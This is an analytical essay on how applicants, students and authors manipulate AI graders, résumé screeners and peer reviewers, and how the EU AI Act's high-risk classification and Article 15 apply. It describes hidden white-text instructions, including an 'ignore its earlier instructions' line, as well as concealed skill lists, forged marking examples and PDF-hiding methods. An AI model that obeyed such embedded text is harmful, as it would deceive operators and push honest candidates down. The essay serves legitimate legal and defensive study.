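# Testing AI graders, hiring screeners and peer reviewers for manipulation under the EU AI Act, and who is liable when it succeeds

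## How AI assesses people and how the people assessed can manipulate it

Schools, employers and scientific conferences now judge written work with large language models, which are AI systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A grader scores students' answers. A screener scores, ranks or filters job applicants, and a reviewer writes or scores reviews of scientific papers. In each case, the person being assessed writes the text the model reads, and can word it to influence the result.

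In 2025 Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, found a line at the bottom of a résumé for an engineering job telling ChatGPT to ignore its earlier instructions and describe the candidate as exceptionally well qualified. The applicant, 23-year-old Tom Oliver, had set the line in white type, and Taylor saw it only because he had turned all the text black for review. Oliver, who did not get the job, had picked up the idea from TikTok and saw nothing wrong with it. He said recruiters were letting AI do the first read and he just needed a first chance. The New York Times reported the case in an article reprinted by The Star as *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025).

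The same report describes a recent graduate who sent out roughly 60 applications and got one interview, then added hidden prompts to her résumé, sent out roughly 30 more and got six. According to Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms*, recruiters warn that the trick does not work and will probably lead to rejection. Neither the graduate nor the recruiters have much evidence. Her two batches went to different employers at different times, and nobody knows which employers used an AI screener. Testing whether hidden text works requires running the same résumé through the same system with and without it.

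### From file to decision

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and divided AI-assisted hiring into parsing, encoding, scoring, shortlisting and a final decision by recruiters. Graders follow much the same course. With the steps spelled out a little further, a typical system works like this:

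1. The applicant or student submits a file, or types into a form.
2. Software extracts the text. It keeps the characters and usually discards their colour, size and place on the page. A screener may also sort them into fields such as skills, experience and education.
3. The operator's software assembles a prompt, the block of text that goes to the model. The prompt holds the job description or marking criteria, instructions on how to score, and the extracted text.
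4. The model processes the prompt and produces an assessment.
5. The software reads a score or a rank order from that assessment.
6. A threshold, such as a pass mark or the first 20 places, separates those who go forward from those who do not.
7. A human decides, often after looking closely only at the people above the threshold.

Step 3 combines the submitted text and the operator's instructions, which were separate until then, into one string. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, studied graders with the usual layout, in which the student's answer is in the middle of the prompt. The grader returns a score *f(q, a, r)*, where *q* is the question, *a* is the answer and *r* is the rubric (the marking criteria). A student can attach an extra string *x* to the answer without changing the question or the rubric, and the manipulation succeeds if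 *f(q, a + x, r)* is greater than *f(q, a, r)*. This takes little inside knowledge. Li and colleagues assume that the student sees only final scores and does not know which model does the grading or what the rubric contains.

Some screeners never put the matter to a language model in words. They turn the résumé and the job description into vectors, lists of numbers that encode meaning, and score the applicant by the cosine of the angle between them:

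cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value approaches 1 as the two vectors get closer to pointing in the same direction. This kind of score involves no instructions that a résumé could override, but adding words to the résumé still changes its vector. A block of skills copied from the job advertisement can therefore raise the score.

Peer review is less uniform. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which runs a large annual conference, began giving every paper an AI-generated review alongside the human ones with its 2026 meeting. These reviews carry no score, and senior committee members see them first. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) contrasts this with informal use, in which a human reviewer runs a manuscript through a chatbot, sometimes against the journal's rules. Nobody has tested this informal process for manipulation,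 because it was never designed.

### Prompt injection and its two kinds

Prompt injection is text placed in the material a model reads to change how the model handles it. The term dates from 2022 and recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C uses a CV-scoring system as the example and argues that the comparison is misleading. Databases treat commands and stored values differently, so programmers can eliminate SQL injection by keeping the two separate. A language model processes instructions and data alike as a sequence of tokens, the word fragments from which it predicts the next one. Developers can label the CV as data, train the model to prioritise the operator's instructions,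 or scan for attacks. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but they do not create a boundary between instructions and data inside the model.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that language models may be a poor fit for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, again ranks prompt injection first among the risks to language model systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (August 2026). If David C is right, no test can show that a grader or screener is immune to manipulation. A test can measure how often manipulation works and how much it changes the result, and someone then has to decide how much is tolerable.

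Instruction injection is text that tells the model what to decide, like Oliver's white line. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found several kinds in real résumés from the recruiting software company hireEZ: simple orders to hire, orders to ignore the screening task, false statements that the applicant had already passed a stage, and combinations of these.

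Data injection adds hidden or false content that changes the assessment without giving the AI an instruction. In résumés, this is mostly invisible lists of skills, along with invented experience or credentials and requirements copied from the job advertisement. The method is older than language-model screening. Fortune (2024) described white-font keywords as a trick that had been around for years, and Zhang and colleagues found hidden skills in résumés from 2019. More than nine in ten of the hidden injections they detected were data injections.

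Zhang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why applicants prefer hiding qualifications to hiding commands. First, a screener that sorts a résumé into fields before scoring it will probably drop a hidden command, but it will put a hidden skill in the skills field and count it. Second, a hidden qualification can raise the score under almost any design, while a command works only if the model follows it. Once a résumé is extracted as plain text, a hidden list of programming tools looks exactly like an honest one, so a filter that searches for commands won't detect it.

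In grading, data injection can also involve false context. In one attack, Li and colleagues put 32 invented marking examples before the student's real answer. Each showed an answer receiving full marks, with a reason. Operators often include genuine marking examples to calibrate a grader, so the forged ones resemble the operator's own material.

### How people hide the text

Zhang and colleagues list four ways to hide text in a PDF. An applicant can match the text's colour to the background, shrink it until no reader would notice it, place it beyond the edge of the page or behind another element, or put it in a layer that extraction software reads but the screen does not show. Common PDF editors and typesetting programs can do all four.

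Applicants can also use other parts of a file, as one candidate in The Star's report did by putting more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a headshot photo. The messages have also grown longer than Oliver's single line. People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* (September 2026), citing Business Insider, describes an application for a legal and compliance job that contained about 1,500 characters of white text on a white background.

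People hide instructions to the model so that human readers won't see them. Text extraction discards colour, so the model receives the same characters whether they are black or white. A student doesn't need to hide the instructions in an online exam if no teacher opens the answers.

### Self-promotion, lies and manipulation

Much of what applicants do to get past an AI screener is harmless. Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025) describes job seekers who use chatbots to rephrase their work history and pick out keywords from job posts, and others who go further and embed hidden text. An applicant who knows Excel and writes "Excel" because the advertisement does misleads neither the recruiter nor the model. A false claim to a degree can deceive a recruiter as easily as a model, but employers were checking degrees long before they had AI screeners. Instruction injection and hidden data injection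 exploit differences in how the model and the recruiter read an application. The model receives text that the human never sees, or treats as an order a sentence that a human would merely find odd.

Some cases remain borderline. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) use "prompt injection" more broadly, for any self-promotional text that adds no qualification and aims to sway the model. They tested one sentence that merely praises the candidate and another that tells the model to rate the candidate above everyone else. The praise is ordinary boasting if it is visible, since a recruiter can discount it, but it is data injection if it is hidden in white type. The second sentence is instruction injection whether or not the recruiter can see it. Hidden text can be data injection even when it is true, because a real skill listed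 in white type still reaches the model without the recruiter's knowledge.

In July 2025 Lin found 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, ranging from a short demand for praise to a full outline of which strengths to stress and which trivial weaknesses to admit. Researchers who hide such instructions can offer a defence that job applicants lack, which is that they are trying to catch human reviewers who use AI against the rules. Teachers do something similar when they hide a request for an absurd word in an assignment to catch students who paste it into a chatbot. But a neutral instruction, such as one to review a different paper, would work just as well as a trap, and the hidden prompts Lin collected consistently favoured the authors. This is a good argument against the defence, but weaker evidence of what any particular author intended. Lin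 notes that many of the prompts were near-identical copies, and classes hiding them as a questionable research practice without alleging malice.

### Who gets hurt

When places are limited, the first people harmed by a manipulated application are the other applicants. In experiments published in June 2026, Baxi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 rank ten résumés from first to tenth. A manipulated résumé with five years' experience could sometimes overtake honest ones with ten. If one applicant climbs four places in such a ranking, the other nine must fall four places between them. Those who fall did nothing to cause it and will usually never find out.

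Even when an exam has no quota and no classmate loses a place, an inflated mark is unfair to students who did the work. Li and colleagues point out that it also gives the teacher a false picture of what the student knows, which can lead to the wrong teaching afterwards. An employer whose screener is manipulated wastes interviews or hires the wrong person. A journal or conference risks accepting a weak paper because of a review that the paper's author dictated.

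Measures against manipulation can also harm honest applicants. Natalie Park, a recruiter for the software company Commercetools, told the Times that she rejects candidates when she finds hidden text, but hidden text is sometimes accidental. Zhang and colleagues built a detector that first flags text by its appearance and then asks GPT-5 whether the passage looks like manipulation. After checking samples by hand, they estimated that 86.1% of the résumés it flagged were real cases, which means about one in seven were false alarms. These typically came from decorative text in the background colour, fragments of watermarks from file converters, and oddly formatted headers and footers. Their second detector compared images of the page with the extracted text, and it sometimes reported visible words as hidden. An employer who rejected every flagged applicant would therefore turn some away because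 of their résumé's formatting.

### The AI Act in outline

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) entered into force on 1 August 2024. Regulators elsewhere have mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, but the EU chose binding rules, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The Act takes its method from product safety law, which requires manufacturers to build safeguards into a product and demonstrate them before selling it. Under the Act, suppliers of certain AI systems must do much the same.

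The EU AI Act divides obligations mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a school, employer or other body that uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells a screener to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A university that commissions a grader and runs it under the university's own name is both.

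The Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include many used in education and recruitment. Their providers must manage risks, control data quality, keep documentation and logs, inform deployers, and make human oversight possible. They must also meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including the Article 15 duty to withstand manipulation. Before a system is sold or used, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements. These duties are not yet in force for the education and employment uses on the Act's list. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

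Many screeners and graders run on a language model from another company. Punzi and colleagues explain that the provider of the finished system remains responsible for its compliance, even when the model's developer holds much of the technical information needed to show it. For example, how vulnerable a model is to prompt injection through a CV depends partly on how its developer trained it, and the company selling the screener may have no way to inspect that training. The company can still test the finished screener with manipulated CVs of its own, but applicants have an incentive to make the screener fail and can keep trying new wordings long after the conformity assessment is over.

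## Which graders, screeners and reviewers count as high-risk

The AI Act requires a provider to make a grader or screener withstand manipulation only if the system is high-risk. A system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, and has little to do with exams or job applications. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, where point 3 deals with education and point 4 with employment. The list is exhaustive, so a use missing from it is not high-risk under this route, however serious a wrong result would be. The Commission can change the list only through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation.

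The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the most detailed official reading of the list and, for now, the best available guide to how the authorities will apply it. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, took comments until 23 June and does not appear to have adopted a final text by early December. It has no formal timetable for doing so, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

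### What points 3 and 4 cover

Point 3 has four entries and point 4 has two. The examples below come from the draft.

| Entry in Annex III | High-risk | Outside the entry, or exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 3(a) Admission or assignment to education | Evaluating applications for a university place | A chatbot that answers questions about admission requirements |
| 3(b) Evaluation of learning outcomes | Proposing grades for exams that count towards a final result | Averaging marks that students have already received |
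| 3(c) Level of education a person will receive or can access | Placing new students in beginner, intermediate or advanced classes | Course suggestions based on interests a student has entered |
| 3(d) Monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour in tests | Watching exam candidates by camera and keystroke analysis | Checking homework for plagiarism |
| 4(a) Recruitment and selection | Ranking applicants, or scoring their written answers | Scheduling interviews |
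| 4(b) Decisions about people at work, including promotion, dismissal and performance evaluation | Suspending online tutors whose performance score falls too low | Polishing the wording of promotion reports that managers have finished |

The Act's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles, give the reasons for classifying these systems as high-risk. According to Recital 56, an AI system used in education can shape the course of someone's studies and career, and so their ability to earn a living, and a badly designed one can repeat old patterns of discrimination against women, disabled people or ethnic minorities. Recital 57 gives similar reasons for employment and adds the risk to workers' rights to data protection and privacy. The European Commission also notes that recruitment is the main way into the labour market, and that employers know far more than candidates about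 the job and the competition for it.

Point 3 applies to public and private institutions at every level, from early childhood to adult education, online or in person. Point 4 covers freelancers and people who find work through platforms. A company's in-house training can also fall under point 4 if an AI system assesses the trainees and the results affect promotion or pay.

Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies for it. According to the European Commission, having a human in the process does not change that purpose, so a grader is not exempt just because it only proposes marks and a teacher makes the decision. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, and a provider therefore cannot escape the classification by adding it. This position is sensible where manipulation is concerned, because a recruiter who reads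 only the first 20 applications in a ranking cannot notice the honest applicant whom a manipulated CV pushed down to 21st.

### The Article 6(3) exemptions

A system can fall within an Annex III entry and still avoid the high-risk class. Article 6(3) exempts it if its provider intends it to do one of four things:

- (a) perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting unstructured text into structured data or finding duplicate files;
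- (b) improve the result of work that a human has already completed, for example by correcting the language of a finished report;
- (c) detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher suddenly marking more harshly, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- (d) prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating the files.

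According to Recital 53, such systems do not usually materially influence the decision. Meeting one condition is enough, and the provider does not have to show separately that the system poses little risk. But the European Commission reads the conditions narrowly. In its view, a system that scores or ranks its input, or sorts it into "useful" and "less useful", does more than a narrow procedural task. A system that makes a specific recommendation about a case does more than prepare for an assessment.

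Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasoning and enter the system in an EU database, where a school or employer can check the claim before buying. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the registration duty but removed two items from the information providers must enter. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment. They can also reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

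None of the exemptions is available to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Estimating from a CV how well someone would do a job is profiling, but sorting people by age or height may not be, since it may involve no prediction or judgement. The exemptions are meant for tools with little influence on a decision about a person, and a tool that evaluates the person is likely to have more.

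### Four common systems

**A final exam grader** is the clearest case. It falls under point 3(b) whether it sets the mark or only proposes one, and so does a system that marks coursework counting towards the final result. No exemption fits. The grader produces a score, which rules out (a) and (d), and it does so before any human has finished marking, which rules out (b) and (c). It probably also profiles the students, because it uses their answers to evaluate their performance. According to the European Commission, (c) does cover a tool that checks a teacher's completed marks for inconsistencies and leaves the teacher to investigate. A tool that marked each script again and substituted its own grade would not qualify.

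**A practice-quiz tool** is outside point 3(b) on the Commission's reading, because the point covers only summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, and not formative evaluation, which helps students improve as they go. A quiz tool can still be high-risk, depending on how schools are meant to use it. One of the Commission's examples is a learning assistant that gives students feedback and also produces end-of-unit reports. It is high-risk because teachers use the reports when deciding grades, so they affect the final result. A quiz that decides who moves up to a more advanced class could fall under point 3(c).

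A court may reject the exclusion for formative tools. Point 3(b) expressly includes cases in which learning outcomes are "used to steer the learning process", and an adaptive quiz steers that process when it chooses the next exercise. The Commission treats steering as one of the effects of summative evaluation. That reading is possible, but the Act's wording does not require it, and a provider that adopts it is relying on a non-binding draft.

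**A CV parser** that only extracts fields is exempt in the draft. The European Commission describes a system that recognises information in CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search, and calls this a narrow procedural task. (It cites point (d), but that condition is in point (a).) But when several AI systems work together and their joint output materially influences a decision, the Commission treats them as one system. A parser that feeds a ranking tool is therefore part of a high-risk system, even if it would be exempt on its own.

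Much of the manipulation takes effect in the parser, which can record a skill hidden in a CV alongside the visible ones. With a stand-alone parser, that skill goes into the database, and a recruiter who searches for it finds the applicant. The parser's provider has no duty under the Act to prevent this. However, the Commission classes as high-risk a sourcing tool that searches an agency's CV database by criteria such as experience and technical skills and produces a shortlist. A database with a good enough search function does almost the same thing.

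**A ranking tool** is high-risk under point 4(a). The European Commission gives the example of software that compares CVs with a job description and produces scores, a top five, or labels such as "high fit". Recruiters in the example can override the results but use them as a main input. The scoring method makes no difference, so a screener that compares vectors without using a language model to judge candidates is still high-risk, because it assesses how well they fit the job. It also evaluates people from their personal data, so no exemption is available.

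### AI reviewers and academic careers

Annex III does not list peer review, and the Commission does not mention it in the draft's education or employment chapters. So an AI reviewer that helps a conference choose papers is probably not high-risk.

An AI system that reviews conference papers probably does not fall under the employment rules, because its purpose is to assess papers. The best argument for including it is that publications decide academic careers, and recital 57 justifies those rules by the effect on career prospects, but a recital cannot add an entry to an exhaustive list. In the closest guidance, a footnote on tenders, the European Commission writes that a system that evaluates bids is not high-risk merely because some bidders are self-employed individuals, unless it in effect selects or evaluates the person instead of the proposal. A paper is similar to a proposal, especially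 if the reviewer does not receive the authors' names. The case under the education rules is no stronger. Some doctoral students need published papers to graduate, but a conference does not use its reviewer to evaluate what they have learned.

If this is right, the Act's duty to withstand manipulation does not apply to AI reviews at a conference such as the AAAI's, or to a human reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot. The hidden instructions Lin found targeted systems that the high-risk rules probably do not cover. Publishers can set their own rules, and the Commission could add peer review to Annex III if the conditions in Article 7 were met.

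An AI peer reviewer falls under point 4 when a university uses it to choose or promote staff. If the university runs it over the papers of everyone on a shortlist and compares the results, the system is evaluating candidates, which point 4(a) covers. If the university does the same with its existing lecturers, point 4(b) applies, because the European Commission counts the quality of someone's work as part of their performance. The Commission also includes qualitative assessments that go directly into an employee's file. A supplier that advertises its reviewer to appointment committees makes hiring part of the system's intended purpose and has to treat the system as high-risk from the start.

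The Act is less clear about an appointment committee that only reads a review a conference's AI system wrote two years earlier. The university is using the output but not operating the system, and the conference never intended the review for hiring, so neither clearly has duties under the Act. An author who manipulated that review would still benefit as much as if the university had commissioned it. If the university fed such reviews into its own tool for scoring candidates, that tool would be high-risk.

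### A teacher who grades with a general chatbot

Under Article 25, someone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the duties of a provider. This expressly includes general-purpose AI systems, such as a chatbot whose seller may never have intended it for marking exams. A teacher who pastes final exam answers into a chatbot and asks for marks appears to be changing its purpose in this way, and so does a recruiter who asks it to rank CVs.

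It is unclear whether using a chatbot to grade, without altering it or offering it to anyone else, changes its intended purpose. The Act's explicit mention of general-purpose systems suggests that it can, but no court has decided the point. It is also unclear who would become the provider. If the school told its teachers to use the chatbot, the provider would probably be the school. If a teacher used it without the school's knowledge, the provider's duties might fall on the teacher, who would probably be unable to prepare technical documentation or carry out a conformity assessment. The practical course for a school is to forbid this use or buy a grader from a provider that has accepted those duties.

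How the teacher uses the chatbot also matters. On the Commission's reading, asking for comments on a practice essay falls outside point 3(b) because that use is formative. Asking the chatbot to tidy up comments on an exam the teacher has already marked could qualify for exemption (b). Asking it for a mark and then adjusting that mark would not qualify, because the teacher had not finished the assessment first.

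Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the original supplier must cooperate with whoever takes over as provider, hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. For a grader, known failure modes could include the kinds of prompt injection that work on the model. Breaching these duties can now lead to a fine. But the duties don't apply if the supplier has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can do this in its terms of use, and the school or teacher would then have to show, without the company's help, that the grader resists manipulation.

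### Tools that flag cheating

A school might use a separate model, called a guard model, to check submissions for hidden text or instructions. The guard model may itself be high-risk, because point 3(d) covers systems for monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

The European Commission's draft is not entirely clear about where point 3(d) ends. It includes systems that work "asynchronously" and gives plagiarism as an example of prohibited behaviour. But it excludes plagiarism checks on homework and essays, because students write them unsupervised and the check comes after submission, with no live monitoring. A guard model that scans coursework is therefore outside point 3(d). One that scans answers from a supervised exam the next morning is harder to classify. It also works after submission, but the behaviour it looks for took place in a controlled test. The Commission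 requires that the tool be intended for use during a controlled test. Read strictly, that excludes a scan the next morning, but this is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of asynchronous systems. While the draft leaves this open, a provider cannot count on the tool being outside the rules.

Even a coursework scanner can come within the rules when a grader uses its output. If the grader automatically lowers the mark of any submission the scanner flags, the two together determine the grade, and the Commission would assess them as one system under point 3(b).

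One of the draft's exemptions in this area is doubtful. A human invigilator notices a student behaving suspiciously in an online test, then asks an AI system to analyse the student's keystrokes and mouse movements to confirm or deny the suspicion. The European Commission exempts this system as one that improves completed human work. But the system evaluates an individual's behaviour from personal data, which looks like profiling under the Commission's own definition, and profiling rules out every exemption. The Commission does not explain why this case is different, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the example.

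Employment has no separate entry for cheating, but point 4(a) covers filtering applications, which a detector does when it removes applicants whose files contain hidden text. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about background checks that flag applicants as high-risk, even where a caseworker formally reviews the file, because the flag heavily influences who advances. False alarms like those in Zhang and colleagues' study could then keep honest applicants from getting a job. A tool that only showed the recruiter all the text in the file, including text invisible on the page, would more plausibly count as performing a narrow procedural task.

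### When the duties begin

None of these classifications has legal effect yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The same dates apply to the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers, including those in Article 25. The EU acted because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will apply the rules.

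The Act's outright prohibitions are separate from its high-risk rules, and most have applied since 2 February 2025. One bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A tool that tries to catch exam cheats by detecting nervousness is therefore already illegal.

Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to systems that were on the market before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. The relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. If a company launches a screener in June 2027 and sells it, unchanged, to an employer in 2029, neither has to meet the high-risk requirements. A competitor that launches an identical product in January 2028 has to meet all of them. This gives providers a reason to launch early, and it could leave employers using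 screeners that nobody has had to test for manipulation.

Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities and already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. A grader first launched for public authorities in 2028 has to comply immediately. A ministry that uses an older screener to recruit civil servants has until 2030, while a private employer with the same kind of screener may never have to comply.

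Whether a grader or screener built on a language model keeps its exemption will depend largely on what counts as a significant design change. Providers replace the underlying model when a better one appears or when its developer withdraws the old one. The Act's recital 177 equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", a term that includes unplanned changes affecting whether a system meets the requirements. A new model can follow hidden instructions that the old one ignored, or the reverse, so the replacement can affect whether the system meets the requirement to withstand manipulation. That is a strong reason to treat the replacement as significant, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 does not settle the question. A provider that wants to keep its exemption will argue that it has changed a component and not the design.

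## What Article 15 requires against manipulation

Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, contains the duty to withstand manipulation. Its five paragraphs don't mention prompt injection, and the same wording applies to an exam grader and to software that helps run a power grid. The 2026 amendments gave providers more time but left the substance of these requirements almost unchanged, according to the law firm William Fry's commentary *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*.

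### The five paragraphs

Paragraph 1 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. The Act does not define the three terms. For a grader, accuracy is roughly how often its marks match those of competent examiners. Robustness is how well it maintains that accuracy when its input or surroundings change, and cybersecurity is its ability to withstand attack.

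Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It names accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, which can be covered only as one of the "other relevant performance metrics". Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. This does not clearly oblige them to publish an attack success rate, the share of manipulated submissions that get a better result than they would have without the manipulation. Article 13 requires broader disclosure than paragraph 3.

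Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to this end. If a system keeps learning after its release, they must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A screener that learns from its own shortlists could develop such a loop if manipulated CVs were shortlisted and it learned to favour the hidden phrases in them.

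Paragraph 5 requires the system to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including corrupted training data, theft of confidential information, and inputs designed to make the model err, which is where prompt injection fits best. The list ends with "model flaws", which the Act does not define and which could also cover a model's tendency to obey text it should only assess. The European Commission's *Article 15* page puts a short, non-binding summary above the official text, and this summary mentions cyber-attacks but not the unauthorised third parties.

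### Errors and attacks

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret paragraph 4 as covering unintended disruptions and paragraph 5 as covering deliberate ones. On that reading, a badly scanned answer sheet would fall under paragraph 4 and a hidden instruction under paragraph 5.

The recitals support this only in part. Recital 75 ties robustness to errors, faults and unexpected situations, and Recital 76 ties cybersecurity to malicious third parties. But Recital 27 includes resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance in technical robustness. Researchers who test AI systems often do the same. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides robustness into adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate manipulation, and natural robustness, which concerns noise and changing data.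 *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which matches the Act's requirements with methods for checking them, also puts resistance to manipulation under robustness.

The choice of paragraph matters because the two set different standards. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes an earlier draft of the article, which required systems to be "resilient" to errors. Lawmakers later changed this to "as resilient as possible", presumably because no system is free of errors. Paragraph 5 has no such qualification, as Nolte and colleagues also point out.

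Paragraph 5 probably does not require a grader to defeat every attack, though it could be read literally that way. It requires measures to detect and resolve attacks, which implies that some will get through. And if prompt injection can never be fully prevented, as David C argued for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the literal reading would ban every grader built on a language model, even though Annex III regulates graders and does not prohibit them. After a failure, a provider would have to show under paragraph 5 that its defences were appropriate to the risk, whereas under paragraph 4 it would have to show that it could not reasonably have done more.

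### Is an applicant an unauthorised third party?

An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV may not be an "unauthorised third party" under paragraph 5, because the employer invited applicants to send CVs. The same doubt applies to a student who hides one in an answer the school asked for. The Act defines neither "unauthorised" nor "third party", and no court has ruled on the phrase.

One argument for leaving applicants out is that "unauthorised" describes the people rather than their actions, and an applicant has permission to submit a CV. Lawmakers could have written "unauthorised attempts" if they had meant the actions. The GDPR also supports this reading, because its definition of a third party excludes the data subject, and the applicant is the data subject of the CV. Recital 76 gives examples such as poisoned training data and weaknesses in the underlying IT infrastructure, which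 suggest an intruder more than someone filling in a form.

But permission extends only to specific acts. A bank customer who is allowed to log in but finds a way to change the balance is still acting without authority. Likewise, an employer that invites applications has not allowed applicants to set their own scores. The GDPR's definition is also weak evidence, because the AI Act expressly adopts some of that law's definitions, including the one for profiling, but not this one.

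The best argument for including applicants is that paragraph 5's list of attacks includes inputs designed to make the model err. People who send such inputs usually have permission to send something. If the paragraph excluded people with that permission, this item would cover little more than files that an intruder had altered in transit. Recital 77 also uses the phrase "unauthorised third parties" and gives adversarial attacks as an example.

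The purpose of the high-risk rules, which is to protect people's education and careers, supports the same conclusion. Applicants have the most to gain from manipulating a screener. If paragraph 5 left them out, providers would have to defend against rare intruders but not against the most likely attackers.

Recital 76 describes the third parties as "malicious", and a court could decide that someone like Tom Oliver was not. He hid a line of white text in his CV and said he only wanted a first chance. However, Article 15 does not require malice, and a recital cannot add a condition to it.

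Researchers who have applied Article 15 tend to assume that it covers manipulation by submitters. In their compliance checklist for recruitment systems, Punzi and colleagues ask under paragraph 5 whether the provider has protocols against "white-fonting attacks", meaning text hidden in white type. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, read the robustness requirement as covering deliberate subversion by users as well as third parties. Neither work settles what "unauthorised" means, and the European Commission's draft guidelines deal only with classification. The Commission plans further guidelines on compliance, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and could clarify the term there.

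Applicants and students who manipulate a system probably are unauthorised third parties. A provider that assumes otherwise takes a considerable risk for little benefit, because it needs much the same defences anyway. Suppose an intruder breaks into an employer's database and adds a hidden instruction to someone's CV. Paragraph 5 clearly covers this, and the screener receives the same text as it would if the applicant had written it. The provider could still argue that break-ins are rare enough to justify only light defences, but it could not argue this about manipulation by applicants, which Zhang and colleagues found in real CVs.

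### What would apply if applicants did not count

Paragraph 4 covers errors that arise from a system's interaction with "natural persons", such as applicants, whether or not anyone is an attacker or lacks authority. A screener that gives the wrong score because of hidden text has made an error in the ordinary sense. Recital 75 also includes harmful behaviour that results from "limitations within the systems", which fairly describes a language model's inability to separate instructions from data.

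If paragraph 4 covers only unintended disruptions, as in Nolte and colleagues' division by cause, and paragraph 5 covers only people without permission to submit, neither covers deliberate manipulation by an applicant. Lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted that gap, so a court that excluded applicants from paragraph 5 would have good reason to include them in paragraph 4.

The accuracy duty would also apply, since a mark that a student has inflated is a wrong mark. But overall accuracy is a poor way to detect manipulation. Suppose a grader marks 1,000 exam scripts and gets 90% of the honest ones right. If 20 students hide an instruction and all wrongly get full marks, the grader is right on 882 scripts (90% of the other 980). Its accuracy falls only from 90% to 88.2%, although the attack worked every time, and an examiner could easily attribute the drop to a harder paper.

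The requirement to perform consistently is more useful. An answer that gets 60 marks on its own should not get 95 when an unrelated sentence is added. A provider can check this with a paired test, grading the same submission with and without the manipulation. Paragraph 1 requires consistency regardless of what the student intended or whether they had authority to submit the text.

### Three acts

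A hidden instruction in a CV is the easiest case, because it is an input designed to make the model err and exploits a known vulnerability. Paragraph 5 applies if applicants can count as unauthorised third parties. If they cannot, paragraph 4 and the accuracy duty still apply. The same is true if the instruction is visible.

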